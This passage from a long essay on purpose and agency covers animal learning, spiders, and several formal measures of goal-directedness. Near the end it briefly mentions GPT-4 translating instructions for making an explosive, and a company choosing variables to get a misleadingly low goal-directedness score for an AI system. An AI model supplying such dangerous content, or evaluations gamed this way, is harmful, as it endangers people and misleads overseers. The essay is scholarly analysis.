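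The number of presses does not seem to be the deciding factor. Adams had rats press about 500 times for only 100 pellets, and they remained sensitive to the change if the training took two days but not if it took ten. The relation between effort and reward matters too. Suppose that one press in ten, on average, earns a pellet. A rat that goes from 10 to 20 presses a minute then gets two pellets a minute instead of one. If a pellet instead becomes available about once a minute, pressing faster soon makes little difference. With these invented rates, Perez and Dickinson's formula for such schedules gives an increase of about 5 per cent, from 0.91 to 0.95 pellets a minute. Rats on the second kind of schedule form habits more readily. Perez and Dickinson suggest that an animal learns what its action achieves by experiencing how closely the rate of the action and the rate of reward are correlated.

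After devaluation, the rats in Dickinson's experiments pressed less but did not stop. Butterfill (2022), in *Lecture 02*, takes this to mean that a habit and knowledge of the outcome can guide the same action at once. He also mentions a cinema study in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at films ate more than others even when it was stale and they disliked it. They presumably moved the popcorn from carton to mouth without difficulty, so by Sommerhoff's test their movements were directed at eating it, although they had little desire for it.

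The finding that briefly trained animals respond to a change in the outcome's value is well established. The experiment reported in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* obtained it without making the animals ill, by letting mice fill up beforehand on the flavour they had been earning. The effect of long training is less reliable. Nelson describes experiments by Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla in which rats with several actions and rewards stayed sensitive to the outcome's value despite extended practice, and *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* calls the results of devaluation studies in people inconsistent. Persistent pressing is also weaker evidence than a fall in pressing. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) point out in *The evaluation of devaluation* that an action can look like a habit because the experimenters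 failed to make the outcome bad enough.

The rat's knowledge may only partly resemble a human reason. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and pressing a lever, for sugar solution. Half the rats became ill straight after a session with sugar, and half became ill six hours later, too late to link the illness to the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats that had become ill straight away performed the action just before the reward less than the others did, but performed the earlier action as much. In a second experiment, the earlier action declined only in rats that had tasted the sugar again since their illness. The rats apparently had to experience the drink as nasty before its new value could influence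 the earlier action. A person who knew that a drink had made them sick would not usually need another sip before deciding not to walk to the shop for more.

A defender of Sommerhoff can accept all of this. For the 1981 experiment, they can take the coenetic variable to be which pellet came before the illness. This determines whether the lever's pellets are still worth having and, in the briefly trained rat, how much it presses. Pressing is appropriate only if the pellets are still good; otherwise it wastes effort, and failing to press for good pellets means missing food. The briefly trained rat therefore has a directive correlation that the overtrained rat lacks, and the definition can capture this difference without mentioning a representation. The representation explains how the rat achieves the correlation, as the sensor and circuit do for the heater.

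### A spider without a plan

*Portia*, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders, shows how easily an observer can infer too much from flexible behaviour. When something blocks the direct way to its prey, it looks over the terrain and then takes a detour, even if this means losing sight of the prey. It looks as if it has worked out a route.

Okasha takes a simpler explanation from the psychologist Louise Barrett, and experiments support it. At each moment the spider chooses its direction according to whether it sees horizontal lines. Branches and stems tend to supply such lines where there is something to walk along, so following this rule leads the spider to its prey. It does not need a map or a plan to go round by the left. Okasha thinks that explaining the detour by the spider's beliefs about the route would be anthropomorphic and would hinder the search for the real mechanism.

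The rule may not explain everything the spiders do. In 2016 Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson reported that *Portia* and related spiders, after viewing two walkways from a tower, usually took the one that led to prey, although they could no longer see the prey when they chose. And even a spider that follows the rule at every step, without planning its route, might represent its goal in some state that keeps it hunting while the prey is out of sight.

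The capacity criterion counts the detour as purposive on either explanation, because the spider's path is matched to the layout of the branches in a way that leads to its prey. The criterion therefore correctly classes the spider as directed at its prey, but it can't be used to determine whether the spider could cope in a world where horizontal lines led nowhere.

### Representation or projection

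Okasha concludes from the failures of the behavioural definitions that either goal-directed processes share an internal feature, most plausibly a representation of the goal that helps to cause them, or they have nothing important in common and we project goals onto them. He does not claim to know that representation can account for every case. It accounts for some animal behaviour, but it would account for a tadpole's development only if genes represented the form of the frog. Some philosophers defend that idea, but it is more controversial than the claim that brains represent things.

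The case for projection rests partly on many psychological studies suggesting that from an early age people see intention and purpose where there is none. Scientists and philosophers may share this bias. If so, a firefly's mating display, a tadpole's metamorphosis and the production of immune cells might belong together only because each looks to us as if someone were aiming at a goal or had designed the process with one in mind. Okasha's suggestion requires only that these processes affect us in a similar way, whereas Woodfield thought the processes themselves resembled wanting.

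This is a plausible account of why we put such different things on one list, but the things on it may still share an objective property. Melons, anvils and dogs can all weigh more than a kilogram. Things over that weight do not form a natural kind, and we can learn nothing about the others from how one of them grew or was made, yet we do not project their weight onto them. Directive correlation could be a similar property. Whether a heater would give 3 kW in a frost does not depend on how anyone sees it. If so, Okasha's argument counts against Sommerhoff's hope that the property would mark off the subject matter of biology, but not against the property being real.

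The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected the choice between real goals and projected ones. In his terms, we take the intentional stance towards something when we predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess computer does this when they expect it to save its queen, without knowing anything about its circuits. For Dennett, the only question is whether it is useful to attribute beliefs and desires to the computer, or for that matter to a person, and there is no further question whether either *really* has them.

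The stance is less permissive than it sounds, because it can fail. It predicts that a rat which dislikes the pellets will press less, which is true of the rat that has earned 100 pellets but not of the one that has earned 500. It may also mislead a biologist about *Portia*. Even where it works, it may add nothing, as with the doorstop whose single "belief" never changes. So Dennett can distinguish better and worse cases for talking of goals, though he expects no sharp line between them.

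Okasha thinks Dennett may well be right that there is no sharp line, since most biological properties come in degrees. He adds that there can still be clear cases on both sides of the borderline ones. No experiment could detect any further difference between a creature that really has beliefs and one that behaves in every possible test as if it had them. Dickinson and Cecilia Heyes proposed behavioural criteria for beliefs and desires in animals, but in a later reply to critics they stressed that the criteria were useful in practice but not logically conclusive.

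### Can a mental state be unconscious?

Okasha says that a representation need not be conscious. Cognitive scientists attribute representations to parts of the brain that work without the person's knowledge, and he hopes that these representations, together with conscious aims, might cover everything goal-directed. Whether such a theory still avoids appealing to intentions depends on whether an unconscious representation of a goal counts as a mental state.

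Someone driving home on a familiar road intends to get there, even while thinking about something else for most of the journey. It would therefore be odd to count only conscious states as mental and conclude that the theory avoids intentions wherever the representation of the goal is unconscious. Butterfill quotes the psychologist Bernhard Hommel's view that conscious experience "does not seem to play a role in ongoing action control". If Hommel is right, awareness is not what enables an intention to guide an action, and removing awareness would leave the rest of the intention in place.

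It seems better to look at what the state does. The briefly trained rat has a state that stands for the pellet, another that links the pellet to pressing, and a value for the pellet that can change. Together they produce behaviour that suits a situation the rat has never met. Perez and Dickinson define goal-directed action as the product of a belief about what the action causes and a desire for that result. This is very close to the definition Richard Taylor offered against the cyberneticians in 1950, and it doesn't require the rat to be aware of wanting a pellet. A theory that requires states of this kind reintroduces intentions under another name, and it excludes the tadpole.

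The spring in the thermostat, by contrast, has one effect, on one switch, and cannot combine with anything else the thermostat has registered to produce a new way of warming the room. Calling the spring a mental state would make the term too broad to be useful, so a theory that requires only this kind of representation does avoid intentions. But the only way to tell that the spring represents 22 °C and not 20 °C is to ask what the thermostat would do at each temperature, which is the question Sommerhoff had already asked.

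## Attempts to measure goal-directedness, 2018 to 2026

Sommerhoff allowed for degrees of directive correlation but had no general scale for them. Since 2018, biologists and computer scientists have proposed several ways to quantify goal-directedness, and critics have asked whether the results reflect the system or the choices of whoever measures it.

### Counting good moves

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, put off the search for a definition and measured persistence and plasticity in two systems that people generally agree are goal-directed. For persistence, they count the moves that bring a system closer to its goal and correct for chance:

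*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

Here *N* is the number of moves, *G* is the number towards the goal, and *R* is the proportion that would be towards the goal if the system moved at random. On an open line *R* is 0.5, so a system that makes 60 of its 100 moves towards the goal has a persistence of 0.2. Persistence is 0 for a system that moves at random and 1 for a system that always moves towards the goal.

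Lee and McShea measure plasticity by how much longer a system's route becomes as it starts further from its goal. They plot route length against starting distance, fit a straight line, and divide 1 by its slope. If each extra centimetre of distance adds two centimetres to the route, plasticity is 0.5. They replaced Braithwaite's question, whether a system reaches its goal under various conditions, because on an unbounded line or plane even a random walk eventually reaches any given point.

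Their first system was the bacterium *E. coli* in a narrow channel, with an attractive chemical that became more concentrated towards one end. The bacteria swim straight for a while, then tumble and set off in a random direction, but they swim for longer when the concentration is rising. Along most of the channel their persistence was about 0.04, so only about 52 moves in 100 went the right way. The second system was a person who moved one finger along a grid on a metal plate to find a heat source hidden underneath. Over 40 runs, the person's persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at all but the longest distances. The person's plasticity was only 0.176, compared with 0.714 for the bacteria, since each extra unit of distance added nearly six steps to the person's route.

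Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness has at least two partly independent components. They warn against ranking the two species, because the tasks were so different. The bacteria's high plasticity should also be treated with some caution, because the calculation included only those that reached a certain line while the camera was following them, which bacteria on long detours were the least likely to do. Lee and McShea doubt that this would distort the slope, but it may well explain why bacteria that went the wrong way 48 times in 100 appeared to take such direct routes.

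The line was arbitrary. When Lee and McShea moved it further up the channel, plasticity for the same bacteria fell from 0.714 to 0.502. The experimenter also has to know the goal beforehand, and Lee and McShea say that their measures cannot identify a goal-directed system. A marble sliding down a bowl of syrup would score 1 for both persistence and plasticity, well above the bacterium and the person. An experimenter could correct for the slope as a constraint, but then *R* is 1 and the formula divides by zero.

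Two works from 2026 add to this approach. *Mind Everywhere* lists persistence and plasticity alongside other marks of goal-directedness, including learning, sensation and having several ways to reach the same goal. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* first restricts the candidates to systems that can maintain their own existence, which excludes the marble but may include a candle flame.

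### The field around the system

McShea also uses field theory to explain what produces persistence and plasticity. According to this theory, every goal-directed system consists of a small entity inside a larger "field" that guides it. A dung beetle, for example, gets its direction from the light around it. In McShea's summary, *Recent Research*, the entity is a homing torpedo and the field is the sound spreading from the target ship. *Field goals* gives the example of a sunflower that turns with the sun and would stop turning without its rays. Because the field surrounds the entity, the field can guide it wherever a disturbance may push it.

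The entity must also be able to stray, because persistence and plasticity arise, McShea (2016) argues in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, when an entity is partly free and partly directed. This freedom requires no gap in the laws of physics. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, compare it to the freedom of helium atoms in a drifting balloon. The balloon determines the atoms' average position, but each atom can move anywhere inside it, even if physical laws fix every collision.

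The field replaces about half of Sommerhoff's common cause. In his terms, the coenetic variable is the ship's position a moment ago, which determines both where the ship is now and, through the sound, how the torpedo turns. The field is the connection through sound, and the theory describes it better than Sommerhoff did because it explains how guidance reaches the torpedo from any direction. But the field alone does not ensure that the turn suits the ship's position. If the ship tows a noisemaker on a long cable, the sound guides the torpedo to the noisemaker instead. One still has to compare the torpedo's turns with the ship's position to find out whether they match.

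The theory also has trouble explaining guidance from within. In the experiment with the metal plate, the person could feel the heat only within about four grid units (roughly 10 cm) of the source. Further away, where no heat guided the finger, persistence was lower but still above chance, partly because the person searched systematically and avoided the edges. McShea suggests that when people want something, the directed entities are their thoughts and behaviour, which would put the field inside the person, but describes this extension as speculative.

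### Agent or device

Computer scientists began from Dennett's idea that we may treat something as having goals when doing so helps us predict it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. On one, the system is a device that follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs. On the other, it is an agent that chooses whatever best serves some goal, apart from occasional errors. If the two are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives:

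*P*(agent, given the behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

*A* is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over the goals it might have. *D* is the probability of the same behaviour if the system is a device, averaged over the rules it might follow.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. A device's next move could depend only on its last move and on what was directly in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, *A* was about 12 in a million and *D* about 13 in a billion, so the probability that it was an agent was 0.999. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was favoured by a factor of more than a hundred million. Following the walls also counted as device behaviour, because the simple rule "turn right at a wall" explains it. A triangle that took 66 steps to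 reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent.

The measure can also handle a change of goal, which Okasha had raised as a difficulty for behavioural definitions. One triangle headed for one balloon and then went to another. The device explanation was better if the calculation assumed a single goal throughout, but the agent explanation was much better if it allowed occasional switches.

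However, a single path gives little evidence of what the triangle would have done if the balloons had been elsewhere. The experimenter could script the triangle's moves in advance, and it would then go to the same square whether or not a balloon was there. Such a triangle would fail Sommerhoff's test but could still be classified as an agent.

The result also depends on the observer, hence the paper's subtitle, *A Relative Definition of Agency*. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it is cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". An observer with unlimited computing power could describe any agent as a device by adding a program that works out what the goal requires. The program lengthens the description by a fixed amount, however long the agent pursues its goal. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest penalising descriptions that take a long time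 to compute, so what counts as an agent depends partly on computing time.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. They represent the goal by a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a value. For a single decision with *n* options, the score is:

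score = max E[ log *p*(action, given the situation) − log(1/*n*) ]

E is the average over what the system actually does. The prediction *p* comes from a model of something that pursues *U* with a given degree of success and is otherwise as random as possible. The maximum is over degrees of success, so a clumsy system can still score above zero.

In the paper's example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model predicts that 80 per cent rate, and its average log probability, using natural logarithms, is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69. A mouse that always turns right, a case not in the paper, is like the heater fixed at 2 kW. It scores 0 because the position of the cheese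 makes no difference to its movements.

This measure is close to a graded version of directive correlation. Of the four combinations of cheese position and mouse movement, only two lead to the cheese, and the score rises as the mouse produces those two more reliably. A system scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect, so the farmer's dance scores zero for rain. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always reaches it, because its failure is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

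The measure helps only a little in distinguishing between rival goals. A theorem in the paper implies that if a falcon's turns affect its meal only through the catch, the turns score at least as highly for the catch as for the meal. The score therefore cannot show that the falcon's goal is the meal rather than the catch. In another test, MacDermott and colleagues calculated the best behaviour for reaching a target region in a small grid, then enlarged the region. The score for the true target fell because reaching it became easier. When they searched for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the behaviour looked like an attempt to reach only the nearest squares of the region.

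The score also depends on how one describes the system. A heater that chooses correctly among three outputs scores log 3, or 1.10. If someone describes the same heater as choosing correctly among thirty outputs, it scores 3.40. Any system that follows a fixed rule can get the maximum score for the goal of following that rule.

A low score may reflect inability rather than a lack of direction. In 2025 Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed a measure for language models that first estimates a model's capabilities, then compares its performance with the best it could achieve by using them. Such a comparison might also suit the patients with a damaged cerebellum, who may spill their water however hard they are trying to drink.

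### Intention as a capacity

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, apply similar reasoning to intention itself. Their basic idea is that an agent intends an outcome *o* of its action *a* if some other action *a*′ would be just as good for the agent once *o* was guaranteed:

value of *a* ≤ value of *a*′ with *o* guaranteed

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, which also destroys Alice's car. If the money is worth 10 to him and the garage 3, burning the garage is worth 7 and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the money were coming anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10, which is better than burning it, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0 and burning it would still be better, so he did not intend to destroy the car. The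 full definition also covers people who act for several reasons, none of which would have been enough alone.

One version of Ward and colleagues' definition of intention depends on what the agent believes and values. It correctly counts the farmer who dances for rain as intending to bring it, because the farmer would see no point in dancing if rain were certain. Sommerhoff's definition left this farmer out. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version that doesn't refer to beliefs or values, in which a system intends an outcome if it would change its behaviour once that outcome was guaranteed. This makes intention a capacity that an experimenter can test. The two versions are certain to agree only for an ideal agent, which would choose the best course under every change in its environment and would change course only if it gained by doing so.

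Earlier experiments with the video game CoinRun illustrate the test. Researchers trained a program in levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they then put a coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end of the level, so it had not been going there to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places took the coin and stopped heading for the end. In the original levels, both programs would have run to the right and collected the coin.

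The test resembles the devaluation experiments on rats, except that it makes the action unnecessary instead of making the result worthless. Suppose the thermostat is heating a room when it is −10 °C outside, and someone lights a 3 kW fire. The thermostat cuts the heater from 2.95 kW to 0.1 kW, and the room settles at 21 °C. If a change of output counts as a change of behaviour, then by this test the thermostat seems to have intended the warmth. But the formal definition is about the kind of rule that links the thermostat's reading to its output, and that rule has not changed.

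In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2023) likewise require more than a lucky fit with the environment. An agent would adapt if its actions affected the world differently, whereas a rock that happens to block a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider. The hunter who learns to aim further ahead with slower cartridges passes this test. The heater with the outdoor sensor fails because it would follow the same rule even if someone insulated the walls.

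It can be hard to guarantee an outcome without changing anything else. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Read literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have revealed what the instructions were for, or made the model give more weight to avoiding harm.

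### Does the observer decide?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They point out that if a maze contains no cheese, every route a mouse takes is equally good, so aimless wandering looks the same as the best possible search. MacDermott and colleagues would give the mouse a score of zero, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score. Scheffler's example of the cat at an empty mousehole raises the same problem. But an experimenter can put cheese in the maze and see what the mouse does, so the example shows only that one situation may be uninformative, not that objective measurement is impossible.

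They also ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. Experiments that swap the cheese or feed the mouse beforehand can settle some of this. If the mouse treats cheddar and brie alike in every test, there may be no fact about which of them it wants, but that is because of how the mouse is, and every observer would find the same. In another of their examples, two mice compete for the cheese and each must anticipate the other. The calculations soon become unmanageable, but so do those for many things that do not depend on an observer, such as next month's weather.

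Examining a system's internals may not reveal its goals. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained other programs to identify a network's task from its weights. These programs did no better than chance. One such failure is weak evidence that goals have no common internal signature, but it is consistent with Sommerhoff's definition, which allows very different mechanisms to serve the same goal.

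Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue more systematically that any judgement about agency depends on four choices: where the system ends, which causal variables to consider, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes count as adaptation. They call these choices a reference frame and leave open how to choose one. The question about the thermostat and the fire depended on the fourth choice. Their own example is a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C, which someone could describe as having that goal.

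Sommerhoff's definition also requires choices, including an outcome, a range of conditions and a fixed background, but these don't make the answer a matter of opinion. The broken thermostat's setting never varies, so it is not directively correlated to anything, whatever outcome an observer proposes. The heater with the outdoor sensor responds correctly to the weather and doesn't respond to the number of guests, whoever is observing it. Speed is relative in much the same way without being subjective. For example, a passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track.

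The comparison with speed is limited because physics has rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, while no such rule connects the bacteria's plasticity of 0.714 with 0.502, or a heater's score of 1.10 with 3.40. Each number is a fact about the system under a particular description, so anyone using the numbers to compare systems must first justify the descriptions. The method of Orseau and colleagues is relative in a stronger sense. Two observers could agree about everything the triangle did and would do, and still give different probabilities because they started with different expectations or had different computing power.

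The score depends on which variables are chosen, and this does the most harm when people leave the choices unstated or make them after seeing the results. MacDermott and colleagues hope their measure will help researchers and companies track how goal-directed AI systems are, but they warn that the score may be misleadingly low if a system pursues something nobody thought to measure. A company that wanted a reassuring score could also get one by choosing convenient variables, so there is good reason to fix the variables before the test and publish them with the score.

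## From purpose to agency, 1978 to 2026

By Sommerhoff's test, the heater with the outdoor sensor is directed at keeping a room at 20 °C. Yet the heater hardly seems to act in the way a falcon does when it hunts. It lacks what philosophers call agency. A system is an agent if some of what happens in it counts as its own action and not merely as an event within it. An agent need not have a mind, since a bacterium might act without thinking or feeling anything. Writers on biology often conflate the claims that a system is purposive, that it is an agent and that it has a mind, although evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

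### Whose guidance?

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt addressed the difference between purpose and agency in *The Problem of Action* (1978). Butterfill, in *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, quotes his statement of the problem, which is to explain the contrast between "what an agent does" and "what merely happens to him". Donald Davidson had proposed that intention marks the difference. Frankfurt objected that the same contrast applies to spiders. A spider moves its legs when it walks along the ground, but it is not walking when a boy moves its legs in the same pattern by pulling strings tied to them. Frankfurt thought we draw this same contrast between a person's actions and twitches, so nothing that spiders lack can explain it. Butterfill asks how sure we are that spiders lack intentions, a fair question after the experiments with *Portia*, but Frankfurt could have used a simpler animal.

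Frankfurt's definition of purposive movement is close to Sommerhoff's and Nagel's. A movement is purposive if adjustments compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with it, and if whatever explains the interference does not also explain the adjustments. The second condition has much the same function as orthogonality.

Frankfurt denied that all purposive movement is action. A person's pupils widen when the light fades, and this meets the capacity criterion because the size of the pupils adjusts to suit the light. But the person does not widen them. A mechanism within the person guides the pupils, whereas the spider itself guides its legs. The capacity criterion cannot separate these cases, because in both the body is built so that its movements suit the circumstances. Frankfurt also required that the agent guide the movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the related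 examples of coughing, blinking and blushing, in which a person does something in a minimal sense but is usually passive.

Guidance is itself a capacity. In another of Frankfurt's examples, a driver lets a car coast downhill and never intervenes, because it is already going where he wants at the right speed. He is still guiding the car because he is ready and able to correct it, although nobody could tell this from the car's path.

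It is less clear what makes the guidance the spider's own, since mechanisms within the spider move its legs too. One answer, which is not Frankfurt's, is that far more of the spider helps control how it walks. Prey, a threat or a gap in the ground can make it stop or turn back. A person's pupils respond mainly to light, focus and arousal, and no plan of the person's can directly stop them from widening in the dark. On this answer, the spider's legs and the person's pupils differ in degree. Nahas similarly complains that the cyberneticians described goals without identifying an agent to whom a goal could belong. Several later theories try to describe that agent.

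### Systems that keep themselves going

One group of theorists starts from the fact that organisms must work to stay in existence. *Organisational teleology 2.0* (Bich 2024) revises an account that Bich developed with Matteo Mossio, based on Mossio's work with Álvaro Moreno. Its basic notion is a constraint, a structure that channels a process and stays the same while the process lasts. A pipe constrains a flow of water, and an enzyme constrains a chemical reaction. In a cell, the constraints help to make one another. Enzymes build the membrane, the membrane keeps in the materials from which the cell makes enzymes, and both need constant replacement. Mossio and Bich call this "closure of constraints". A system with closure exists because of what it does, and they conclude that its fundamental goal is to maintain itself.

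An artefact's purpose, by contrast, belongs to its designer or user on this view. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which proposes a general theory of agency, treats the thermostat this way. That is not quite right, because a thermostat holds a room near 20 °C regardless of what anyone wants. It lacks a stake in the result, since it lasts as long in a cold room as in a warm one. Even with a stake, it would lack closure. If its circuit failed below 5 °C, heating the room would help keep the thermostat running, but it still would not make or repair any of its parts.

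A candle flame comes closer to agency. It keeps up its own supply of fuel, and its heat shapes the cup that holds the melted wax, but it does not make the wick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry allows that a fire is active when it burns a log, though not in the sense in which a cat acts when it stalks a bird. *A Matter of Time* bases agency on an organisation that produces the constraints through which it continues to act, and rejects persistence or a flow of energy alone as insufficient. The cup of wax is a constraint that the flame does produce, which suggests that a flame and a cell differ partly in how many constraints they produce and how far those constraints depend on one another.

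Bich now considers closure too narrow a basis for purpose. A system with closure might rebuild its parts while always doing the same thing, whereas organisms change what they do as conditions change. He therefore adds regulatory control, a system's capacity to control its own processes in ways that maintain it. For example, *E. coli* makes enzymes for digesting lactose when lactose is present and glucose is scarce. The sugar supply determines both which enzymes would be useful and which the cell makes, so this is directive correlation. Bich's revision in effect combines self-production with the capacity criterion.

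Self-maintenance is a poor guide to what particular actions are for. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, describe *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials whose males mate so frantically that they develop anaemia, liver damage and bleeding in the gut. They die shortly after the breeding season, while males that experimenters keep from mating live longer. The mating has an aim, but it is hardly the male's own survival. Mossio and Bich could say that self-maintenance makes the animal an agent without being the aim of everything it does. That position is easier to defend, but they would then need another test to identify the aim of the mating.

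In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Pierrick Bourrat and Andrew Barron consider reproduction as well as survival. They ask whether an entity placed at a random spot in its normal surroundings would maintain itself and multiply. A free-living cell would, as would a hive of bees, which beekeepers routinely move, but a gene or a kidney would not, because it works only when fitted into a particular place. This gives some support to Frankfurt's view that a mechanism can be purposive without being an agent. But some retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that carry instructions for copying themselves around the genome, pass the test if their surroundings are the inside of a cell. Bourrat and Barron claim only that passing makes something a *candidate* for having goals. They also treat agency and goal-directedness as the same thing in biology, so their account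 cannot address whether one is enough for the other.

### Responding to opportunities

Denis Walsh and Fermín Fulda give an "ecological" account of agency, on which an agent responds to what its surroundings offer or threaten, given its goals and abilities. The psychologist James Gibson called such opportunities affordances. A rising concentration of sugar is an opportunity for *E. coli*, which can swim towards sugar and digest it, but not for a virus. Fulda uses bacteria to argue against the assumption that anything without a mind must be an automaton. He thinks bacteria adapt too flexibly to be automata but cannot respond to reasons as a thinker can, so he counts them as agents without cognition.

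The ecological account has a problem, because nothing counts as an opportunity until we know the organism's goal. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* contrasts the organisational approach, which tries to explain purposiveness, with the ecological one, which takes it as given and uses it to explain other things. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda requires any account to locate agency among natural causes and to show that explanations cannot do without it. The ecological account has more to offer on the second requirement.

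If any condition that bears on a goal is an opportunity, a cold room is an opportunity for a thermostat. A bacterium has many more responses, but Ashby's measure of variety already covers that difference, without setting the number of responses at which agency begins. Nahas, who builds on the ecological account, accepts that the account may leave unclear which systems it applies to. He suggests that an agent pursues a way of life, in which many goal-directed activities fit together over its life cycle. Unlike the thermostat, the male *Antechinus* has a way of life in this sense, although it dies early.

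### Markers and mistakes

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, think that being goal-directed means being able to get things right or wrong. They start from Nagel's idea that a part's function contributes to the goal of a larger system. They add that the system pursues the goal by acting, and that its actions can be appropriate and timely or not. Blood, for instance, can clot when there is no wound, or clot too late. A system can meet or fail these standards without intention, consciousness or language.

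Their account of how clotting starts also shows how it can go wrong. Platelets, the cell fragments that begin a clot, detect an injury only indirectly, through a receptor for a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein to which an injury reliably exposes them. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker for the injury. Almost anything can serve as a marker if it reliably accompanies what matters, and an animal can learn new ones. But a marker can also appear without what it normally accompanies, which makes mistakes and mimicry possible. For example, when a fatty deposit in a coronary artery ruptures, it exposes collagen, and the resulting clot can cause a heart attack.

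In Sommerhoff's terms, the injury is the coenetic variable, and the marker links it to the response. The heater with the outdoor sensor also has a marker, the sensor's temperature, which normally varies with the room's heat loss. An ice pack on the sensor causes the same kind of error as the ruptured deposit, so the capacity for error does not distinguish organisms from heaters.

Clotting and the heater may differ in where the standard comes from. Hill and colleagues base their argument on survival goals, such as feeding and keeping warm. A misplaced clot can kill the patient, while an overheated room does the heater no harm, so their condition seems to depend on something like self-maintenance. Hill and colleagues also apply the idea of action below the level of the whole organism. They suggest that creatures with beliefs and desires are an elaborate case of a "Minimal Biological Agent",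 and that clotting may be a better model of the basic case. Frankfurt would surely have grouped clotting with pupil dilation.

### What happens after a failure

Barandiaran and Rama look at how a system behaves after it fails. They picture its goals as nested. In their example, someone at a party wants ginger ale in a favourite glass, which requires finding both the drink and the glass. If the refrigerator has no ginger ale, the pantry or a shop may have some. If every way of getting it fails, the person has to replace that goal with another that serves the same higher goal, which might be to feel at ease with friends. The highest goal is to maintain the person's whole network of habits.

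On this account, a system must start its behaviour in relation to a goal and be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to other means. If it succeeds, it should move on to something else. If it fails, it should adjust, try another way, or give up and turn to something that makes sense given its other goals. A washing machine stuck in one program does none of this. A robot that stops after finishing a task may only have reached the end of its instructions. The system need not show the whole pattern every time, but it must be organised so that it would if circumstances required it. This extends the idea of a capacity to include what a system would do after failing.

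Their main case is the A-not-B error, which the psychologist Jean Piaget described in infants of about 8 to 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy at place A, and the infant finds it there at least three times. The experimenter then hides it at B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A. The error becomes more likely the more often the toy has been at A.

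Other experiments suggest that the infant is doing more than repeating a movement. If someone moves box A while an infant is crawling towards it, the infant changes course. After searching in the wrong place, infants look more at the people around them, which researchers take as a sign that they expected to find the toy. Infants who sat for the earlier trials and then stand for the B trials do better, so the posture and movements they have practised seem to draw them towards A. Barandiaran and Rama conclude that a habit is competing with the goal of getting the toy. The best evidence for that goal would be infants who go straight from A to B after failing. Barandiaran and Rama heard from experimenters that this sometimes happens, but found hardly any published record of it.

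Sommerhoff's definition can explain how a purposive reach misses. On the last trial, the infant's reach suits the toy's earlier positions but not its present one, like the turn of a trained rat after someone has moved the food. The definition does not cover the infant's reaction to missing.

Barandiaran and Rama accept that artefacts can be goal-directed but say they are not purposeful, because designers or users assign their goals. They reserve "intentional agency" for systems that can reorganise their own goals, as Ackoff did with "purposeful". The infants seem to have a goal but no control, in this situation, over how it competes with the habit.

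### How far ahead a system predicts

The neuroscientist Karl Friston locates agency in prediction. As Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) summarises his view, an agent predicts the results of its behaviour, compares them with what happens and tries to reduce the difference. The mathematics begins with a model that gives each possible observation a probability *p*. Free energy is a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise of an observation:

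free energy ≥ −log *p*(observation)

An observation with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1000 has about 10 bits. A system can lower its free energy by changing its model or what it observes.

This does not distinguish agents from other systems, because the same mathematics can describe the weather. Researchers working with the theory have therefore proposed classifying systems by how far their models extend in time. A simple system reduces only its present free energy. A system whose model extends further predicts the likely results of several actions and chooses the action with the lowest *expected* free energy. Its goal is then a predicted state, which can guide the action even if it never occurs.

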